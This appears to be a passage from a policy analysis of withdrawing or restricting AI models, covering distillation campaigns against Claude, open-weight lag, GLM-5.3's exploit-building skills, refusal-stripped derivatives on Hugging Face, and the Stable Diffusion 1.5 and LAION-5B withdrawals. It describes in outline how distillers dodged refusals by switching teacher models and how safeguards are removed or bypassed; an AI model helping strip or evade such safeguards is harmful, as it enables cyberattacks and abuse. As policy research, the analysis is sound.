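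When TechInformed covered the February accusations, none of the three accused firms had responded publicly or answered requests for comment. The Chinese government responded to the American pressure in September, warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

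All the exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these firms and has lobbied for tighter limits on selling them chips. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the figures it cites. The agencies' advisory supports the general accusation, but its list of the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1, but the list is still unreliable evidence of which models were used to train the original version.

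### How much the copying contributed

Distillation can pass on some ability, but it is harder to tell how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. That share determines how far they would fall behind if the supply of answers stopped.

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Anthropic wrote in February that the firms' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The White House was more reserved about the results in an April memo, which said the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

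*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". A developer with no training process of its own for some skill can gain a great deal by quickly collecting the best model's answers. But in Lambert's view, most distillation is fairly harmless work that uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has. Several different models could provide much of that help.

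DeepSeek's own results suggest that a lab can also build reasoning skill without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained an experimental version called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct answers and giving it no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is higher than any score in the earlier table, though R1-Zero is also much larger than the models listed there. The evidence is not conclusive, because R1-Zero was built from DeepSeek's V3 model, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek used distilled data for V3 as well.

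None of these sources measures how much distillation contributed on its own. SCSP says that benchmark scores can't separate a firm's own progress from what it copied. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the harvested answers, but only the accused firms have the material to do that.

Cutting off access would hold the Chinese models back considerably if the agencies are right, but if Lambert is closer to the truth, these firms would lose some convenience and fall behind on a few skills. Lambert's view seems more likely for mathematics, where R1-Zero learned by checking its own answers. The agencies' view is more plausible for long software projects, which most of the campaigns targeted and where good practice problems are harder to make.

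### The stock and the flow

Withdrawing a model stops distillers from collecting new answers from it, but they keep the answers they have already recorded. Withdrawal therefore prevents only what they would have gained from collecting more.

For a single skill, that benefit can disappear quickly. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would take about half an hour to match the 59,000 replies collected for s1, and less than seven hours to match the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models. A real distiller would be slower because it would have to write good prompts and throw away many replies. But a government that took a week to decide on a shutdown would probably be too late to protect one narrow skill from a campaign of that size.

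Alibaba nonetheless continued past 151 million exchanges, presumably because it still found new answers useful. It wanted to copy many skills, including multi-step software work, and it trained three successive versions of its Qwen models on the results. The models being copied also improve. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Evidently it expected to learn more from the new model than from further answers from the old one.

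Withdrawing a model should therefore limit distillation most when the model is new and clearly better than any other available teacher. By the time a developer retires an old model, distillers have had months to collect its outputs and have usually switched to another.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, three days after releasing it. The suspension probably reduced how much distillers could collect from it that month. But Opus 4.8 stayed online, and Z.AI was recording Opus 4.8's reasoning in June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and distillers could copy it again. The US agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If Moonshot collected most of that data after 1 July, the suspension delayed the copying by less than three weeks.

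Restricting release seems to have worked better. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only approved organisations could use. Anthropic could have missed a careful intruder, and the White House apparently feared that it had. But a few vetted customers are much easier to watch than the general public, and an unusual volume of requests from one of them would stand out.

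The stock of model outputs can also grow after the original teacher is withdrawn. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those vendors could keep selling them even if Claude were withdrawn. A published student model can also become a teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues list Bespoke-32B, a model trained on 17,000 examples from R1, which scored 63.3% on AIME, higher than s1. Anyone with a copy of R1 can produce more such examples, even if the models R1 may have learned from are withdrawn.

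Banning a distiller's account makes one part of the outputs it has saved, Claude's encrypted reasoning, much harder to exploit. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning of its newest Claude models, and only the account that created it, or a linked one, can use it in later requests. The ban doesn't affect reasoning that the distiller has already got Claude to write out in plain text.

Developers can also reduce the amount of data distillers collect while keeping the model on sale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut this amount by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is the same range.

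Where the true figure falls in that range matters a lot. Suppose the cut applied equally to a campaign of 3 million exchanges a day. A 90% cut would leave 300,000 a day, and the distiller could still gather 800,000 examples in under three days. With a 99% cut, gathering that many would take almost four weeks at 30,000 a day. The true reduction may also be smaller, because Anthropic can count only the distillers it has detected.

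Even so, measures like these compare well with a shutdown. A shutdown stops all further collection of one model's outputs, but every legitimate customer loses that model too, and distillers can turn to another. The agencies also suggest subtly altering replies when a developer suspects distillation, so that the student model learns less from them. Some honest customers would then get worse answers without knowing why. If the October figures prove accurate, fear of distillation alone is a weak reason to withdraw a model that is already on public sale.

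### Whether the safeguards carry over

How much the leftover copies matter depends partly on whether a student refuses the same dangerous requests as its teacher. Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that safeguards "do not transfer". In the September report, it referred to its own research on distillation but published no data from it. The October post makes the narrower claim that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

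The White House memo made a similar claim about a different kind of safeguard. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo said distillation can strip away guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those guardrails have little bearing on hacking or weapons.

Independent evidence from 2023 suggests the opposite. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models wrote less toxic text the more of ChatGPT's replies they trained on, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers tested for toxic language, not whether the models would help with an attack.

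Both findings make sense because the safeguards sit in different places. A host's filters, monitoring and account bans are separate from the model's replies, so a student model can't learn them. Refusals are part of the replies, so a student can learn them if the distiller asks questions that provoke them and keeps the results. The 2023 researchers used ordinary conversations, which included refusals. The campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding and reasoning, where refusals are rarer, and a distiller who wanted only the skill would discard them anyway. Anthropic is therefore probably right about these campaigns, though it has not published its evidence.

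A student model's developer can still add its own safeguards. For R1, DeepSeek trained a second model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, then used it to reward R1 for safe replies. But if a developer publishes the model's weights, users can remove this safety training.

Anthropic also says that, in its research, a model distilled from a leading one could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Better general reasoning would carry over to both. In almost the opposite result, Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that broad imitation improved nothing that the examples did not cover. Stronger student models and training on recorded reasoning could explain the difference, but without Anthropic's data it is hard to know how large the effect is. If it is large, a teacher's refusals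 on dangerous topics give limited protection, because a distiller can strengthen a student's dangerous abilities by asking harmless questions about mathematics and code.

Refusals seem to make it harder to copy a dangerous skill directly. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to collect examples of Fable's hacking skill, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. By Anthropic's account, Z.AI's staff then chose models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. They took answers from another American developer's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

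## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: downloadable models and removal from a hosting site

Z.AI finished GLM-5.3 anyway and published its weights at the end of August 2026, and nobody can now recall them. Releases like this one limit what withdrawing a hosted model can achieve, because anyone can then download a model with similar abilities. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, a developer that withdraws a model with a unique ability on launch day keeps that ability scarce for about four months, but one that waits three months to withdraw it keeps it scarce for only about one more month.

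### How far behind open-weight models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US testing body that checked Fable 5's safeguards, also measures the lag. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it tested the weights without any filters that Z.AI adds to its online service. It used nine sets of problems in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, then placed GLM-5.2 and earlier models on one scale using a statistical method that accounts for each problem's difficulty. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was about six months overall and four months in hacking.

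This assessment was less favorable than early coverage such as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which had described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model receives a flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, together with the official fix, and earns points based on how powerful an attack it can build. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

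However, CAISI had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests. The public can't do that, so the gap would be narrower for an ordinary misuser. GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it.

AISI based its own estimate of 4 to 7 months on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level. On the simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled, so the lag was longer on that test. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill to continue or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have nobody defending them.

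The newest figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026. For each major open-weight release since May 2024, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability to when the weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime.

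Other groups have used narrower measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. CAISI returned to the question in September with a test of GLM-5.3, and Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) reports the results.

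| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July, hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September, hacking (in Vonk) | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | leading open models | 4.4 months |
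| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

CAISI's and Barry's estimates for the same model differ by two or three months, so the choice of test matters a good deal. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, because public questions can end up in a model's training data and developers can tune a model towards them. Similarly, Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test.

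Older comparisons also depend on the tests used. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the closed models of July 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averages four other tests and concludes that Llama had only just caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The time a withdrawal can buy

Raschka's data give a rough estimate of how long permanently withdrawing Fable 5 could have kept its level of general ability out of free circulation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the general index when its weights came out on 4 November. The delay would therefore have been 148 days at most, and only if no other company had offered a hosted equivalent. It might have been longer for hacking, because the best open-weight models were further behind in that area.

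A developer gains more time by never releasing a model widely than by withdrawing it afterwards. All these lags start from the day the public could first use the closed model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Distillation is one reason these lags are short, so restricting a model from the start may also lengthen them.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Its value depends on how quickly they can fix software and get the fixes to users. In an October test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into attacks that work when someone clicks a link. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who has written a fix may therefore still be exposed until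 everyone has installed it.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards.

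Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company wanted to improve the model at coding and finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than intended. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on the same benchmark.

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights. Z.AI conceded on the day of the announcement that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

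The delay could still have done some good. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and a partner with early access could have fixed a few in two weeks. The delay also gave Z.AI a last chance to cancel the release, but it had already announced the date and did not change its plans after the tests.

A month after the release, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GLM-5.3 known flaws in Chrome's code engine, and it built a complete working exploit in 12% of attempts. According to Vonk, that was 50 successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a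 day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so Anthropic's analysis needs outside support. CAISI and the security firm Irregular provide some. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, though clearly weaker than the best American models. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

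The results from Anthropic and CAISI are compatible because the two organizations compared GLM-5.3 with different models. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model from April, but was well behind the strongest models of September, which CAISI used. By the first comparison, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders less than five months, in which members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That is a respectable result for a restriction that few expected to last, though the flaws must also be repaired once found.

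Reassurance about open-weight models can go out of date quickly. In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on all 41 ExploitBench flaws, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this result as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might be greater than the threat justified. Within weeks, Z.AI had published a model that could build complete exploits.

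There is much less evidence of actual harm. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The observation deserves some weight because the most alarming predictions were that criminals would use the model at once. But fewer than six weeks had passed since the release. Using a private copy also leaves no record with the model's developer, and an investigator who recovers a malicious program can't easily tell which model wrote it.

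### Leaving attack material out of the training data

Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

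Most of the increase remained, presumably because a model that gets better at programming and long tasks also gets better at breaking into computer systems. To remove more of it, a developer would probably have to make the model worse at ordinary programming, which customers pay for.

Filtering does have an advantage over refusal training when the developer intends to publish the weights. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it skills that the developer left out of its training. Adding those skills would take suitable training material and much more computing time. An uploader was already advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. If the changes affect only its refusals, that version should still be somewhat worse at hacking than the model Moonshot could have released without filtering.

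Delaying a model's release helps defenders only until the release date, while leaving material out of the training data still affects every copy afterwards. Neither measure did much to limit the best open-weight models of 2026. GLM-5.3 was released two weeks late, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

### One derivative removed from Hugging Face

Modified versions of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed were online within days of the release. In early October, Hugging Face took down one whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were tagged as having their safeguards removed, and that many more remained in November. The uploader of the deleted model still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, under the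 same name without the words about offensive use, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, so a model without safeguards is acceptable unless someone made it for attacks. This rule is workable for a website because moderators can read a description far more quickly than they can test a model of this size, but an uploader may be able to comply by changing the description. The rule also does not explain why another GLM-5.3 derivative, found by Stokel-Walker, stayed up when its page described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

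Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. But he objects to distributing the modified models to everyone without restriction, which he says makes the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, also called such models "certainly problematic".

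The money and skill required support Woodward's distinction. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200 in computing time. A criminal group could easily afford that, but few casual users have the experience. If the uploads were taken down, each person who wanted a model without refusals would have to do that work themselves.

The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't mean that anyone will use it for harm. Defenders do need such answers. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its servers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports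 his argument alongside a critic's reply that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Andrew Arditi, whose research in 2024 helped to explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

The October removal alone probably barely reduced risk, because the same person's nearly identical model was still available on the same site. Removing all such modified copies at once would do more, but the original GLM-5.3 would still be available. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so someone intent on misuse might not need a modified copy.

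The case for removing the models from Hugging Face therefore rests mostly on people who wouldn't look for them elsewhere. There may be many such people, but nobody has counted how many of them download these models or studied what they do when a page disappears.

### What it costs to run a very large model

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which must fit in the memory of the chips that run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.3's predecessor, which has the same design, in a compressed form that uses one byte per weight, and checked that the compression did not make the model noticeably worse. In that form, GLM-5.3 would take up about 753 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chip types CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Six H200s would hold the weights but leave little memory for running the model, and a standard server has eight.

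Ordinary home computers fall far short of this, but people can rent such chips by the hour. In the Anthropic figures in Vonk's article, 2,200 hours on one chip are valued at about $4,400, or $2 an hour. At that rate, eight chips cost $16 an hour or $384 a day, and at twice that rate, still less than $800 a day.

Hosted access is even cheaper for anyone who doesn't need a whole server. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI charges $4.40 per million output tokens and at most $1.40 per million input tokens, and its subscriptions start at $18 a month. Other companies, called inference providers, host the same weights and also charge by the token. They can sell access cheaply because many customers share each machine. They also handle the installation, so a customer needs only an account and a way to pay.

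In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights, to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. It took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. Renting four H200s, enough to hold the model, for the same eight hours would cost $64 at $2 per hour each.

If every inference provider dropped the model, the same attack would cost about $44 more. The attacker would also have to rent the server, install the software and get it working, which could easily take a beginner several days but might be routine for a professional. The extra money would deter almost nobody with a serious target, but the extra work might deter a lot of people who were only curious, or who wanted to try many small frauds and see which ones paid.

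### Acting against hosts instead of files

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a government could effectively ban a dangerous open-weight model. MacCarthy says that people who wanted to misuse the model would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. The ban, in MacCarthy's view, would drive the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. MacCarthy also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who disagrees, saying that weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers".

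Peng seems right about the files, and MacCarthy has the stronger argument about the computers. People need to find the files only once and can then keep them or pass them on, but they need computing power every time they use the model. For a model as large as GLM-5.3, nearly everyone has to rent that power. An order to stop hosting the model on rented computers therefore remains effective after the files have spread, while deleting the files from a download site does not.

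An inference provider chooses and installs the model and receives every request, so it could remove the model, or keep it and add the filters and account bans that Z.AI could not attach to the weights. But a cloud company that rents out whole servers may not know which model a customer is running. To enforce a ban, it would have to inspect its customers' work, which many would reasonably object to, or verify customers' identities before renting them large machines.

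For most purposes, a filtering requirement looks better than a hosting ban. It keeps the model available to the startups and software maintainers who rely on it, and restores some of the monitoring lost when the developer published the weights. But it would also bring back the problem Hugging Face had in July. Large organisations could avoid this by running the model themselves, while a small security team would have to persuade its provider to make an exception.

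The more serious limit is that American rules don't reach foreign providers. Z.AI runs its own service from China, and someone who loses access to an American provider for misuse can buy from Z.AI, or from a provider in a third country, at much the same price. MacCarthy admits that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks. Without that cooperation, an American rule would mainly affect people who prefer American providers or don't know of any others. It would also affect criminals who are unwilling to send their plans to a foreign company, though they can rent a server and run the model themselves.

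As of August, the American government was not trying any of this. MacCarthy reports that its voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, after a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies.

Any control over hosts would also weaken as models get smaller. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models from a year or less before. That finding concerns general ability, and small models may take longer to catch up in hacking. If the finding roughly holds, hosts could restrict an ability only for the months between the release of the first open-weight model that has it, which needs a rented server, and the first that runs on a home computer. Image models have been small enough for home computers for years.

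## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the LAION-5B dataset

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a small image model that turns a written description into a picture. The American company Runway published its weights in October 2022. By January 2024, as Gupta (2024) observed, one-click software let "anyone with a laptop" run and retrain models of many kinds. Pressure on hosts might limit a tool like the image editing in the chatbot Grok or a model as large as GLM-5.3, but it does little about a model that runs on a laptop. When Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, anyone who already had the file could keep using it.

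### A dataset made of links

The model's developers trained it on images listed in LAION-5B, a dataset published by the nonprofit organisation LAION. The dataset is a list of about 5.8 billion web links to images, with captions. It doesn't include the images themselves, so developers have to download them from the links before training.

Some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), a study for the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view them, and used other software to find more suspected images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the study found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

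LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It then did its own count using Thiel's list and more than 16 million image fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It calls this an upper bound and thinks that more than half of the links were already dead. But the bound covers only images that somebody had already identified, because the count relied on matching known images.

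Unlike a file of weights, a list of links can be partly disabled after it has been copied. If a website deletes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy of the list, including copies LAION doesn't know about. The Stanford researchers reported the addresses to American and Canadian child protection centres so that the images could be taken down. This is the closest thing to a recall in this case, but it doesn't affect images that developers had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

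The list itself was harder to withdraw. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* warns that cleaning an open dataset, or stopping its distribution, is difficult when no central authority hosts the data. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) describes how the child safety nonprofit later found what appeared to be a copy of the original list on a hosting site, which disabled access after Thorn reported it.

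On 30 August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links, urged laboratories to switch to it, and gave holders of the old list a way to clean their copies. AISI suggested releasing safer replacements for harmful open-weight models. This should work better for a dataset like this one than for most models, because the replacement is almost as large as the original and an honest laboratory loses very little by switching.

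LAION also argues, fairly, that outsiders could find the illegal links only because the dataset was public. Outsiders can't inspect training data that developers keep secret, and if exposure leads only to withdrawal, other developers have a reason to keep theirs secret too.

### Runway removes the model

Taking down the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel welcomed LAION's cleaned version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford and Thorn had reported in June 2023 that offenders were misusing Stable Diffusion 1.5. Clean training data might not have prevented this. Thorn explains that a model can also become able to produce such images by combining things it has learned from legal ones.

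Runway took the model down from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still public. Harris and Willner wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that the removal was "seemingly in response to our questions". The timing makes that plausible, but Runway has not confirmed it. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner only that it had not taken the model down.

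The removal affected only one page. Another platform kept offering the model, along with hundreds of derivatives, and told Harris and Willner that it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. Somebody else had re-uploaded the weights by 7 September, at most nine days after the removal, with the label "legacy deprecated". By July 2025, a would-be developer who had reached the dead link, and who showed no sign of bad intentions, needed to ask only one question on a support forum to be pointed to a copy with the same content.

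Monthly downloads from the main public copy still appear to have fallen by about 60% in the 15 months after the removal. In the month before the removal, people and programs downloaded the model from Runway's page more than 6 million times, making it the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. In November 2025, the counter on the re-uploaded copy showed 2.36 million downloads. Such counters normally cover the previous 30 days.

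These numbers are a poor measure of how many people use the model. Some servers download a fresh copy every time they start, which inflates the count. Someone who saved the file in 2023 and still uses it every day isn't counted, and neither is anyone who gets it from another site.

### What happened to retracted face datasets

Better evidence on withdrawn files comes from research on face recognition. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) followed two datasets whose creators took them down in April 2019 after critics raised privacy concerns. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photographs of people it called celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary citizens. DukeMTMC contained video of people walking around Duke University's campus.

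The researchers collected about 1,400 papers for each dataset that cited either the original or a known derivative, such as a cropped version or a model trained on the images. They drew a 20% sample, and Peng read each paper to see what it had used. These are the uses they found in sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals:

| What the paper used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
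| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so the total runs to hundreds of uses. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers could not find every derivative and did not look at use outside published research. But some of the papers may describe work that began before April 2019. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers called the removal of DukeMTMC "only a cosmetic response".

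That verdict may be slightly too harsh, because their figures also suggest that removing a file can stop people using that particular file. When the researchers did the study, they could find no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC. They counted 13 direct uses of it in the sampled papers from before 2020, and one in 2020. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from third parties, and its direct uses fell much less, from 30 before 2020 to 11 in 2020. The numbers are small, but the difference is what we would expect if access matters. Removing the original did little for the people in the Duke videos, though, because one cropped version of the footage remained online and accounted for 63 of the 73 uses.

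Peng and colleagues say a retraction can reduce harm by making the data unavailable or by telling researchers to stop using it. The first failed for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC because copies and derivatives had already spread. The researchers think the second failed partly because neither dataset's creators gave clear instructions. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's own page simply disappeared. By contrast, the creators of Tiny Images, another retracted dataset, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Peng and colleagues did not count later uses of Tiny Images, so we can't tell from their study whether a clear request works better.

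Weak evidence suggests that use eventually declines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the later search used a different method, and researchers tend to abandon old datasets anyway.

### Old copies and new projects

A withdrawal could therefore fail to stop people using the copies they have, yet still persuade others to build their next project on something else. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the evidence that withdrawal failed to stop existing use is much stronger than the evidence that it changed what others chose to build on.

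In November 2024, Thorn reported that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on adult material were still the most popular means of making abuse images in the offender communities it studied. Runway's removal did not extend to those versions. Thorn's report came less than three months after the removal, too soon to detect a slow decline in their use.

The drop in downloads might mean that fewer people were starting new projects with the model. It might also mean that the model was getting old, since Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train it, had already released newer versions. Nobody can tell how much of the drop the removal caused without comparing the model with an image model of the same age that stayed online.

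Runway's explanation probably didn't discourage people from using copies. Like Microsoft's remark about the research challenge, it described the model as out of date and didn't mention anyone using it to harm children, so it gave hobbyists no moral reason to avoid the copy that appeared the following week. LAION did much better by giving its reason, asking people to stop using the old list and offering a new one. If either withdrawal changed what developers chose next, it was more likely LAION's. IEEE Spectrum quotes Stability AI as saying that its later models used filtered training data, but some of those models came out before Thiel's report, so LAION's withdrawal can't explain all of that change.

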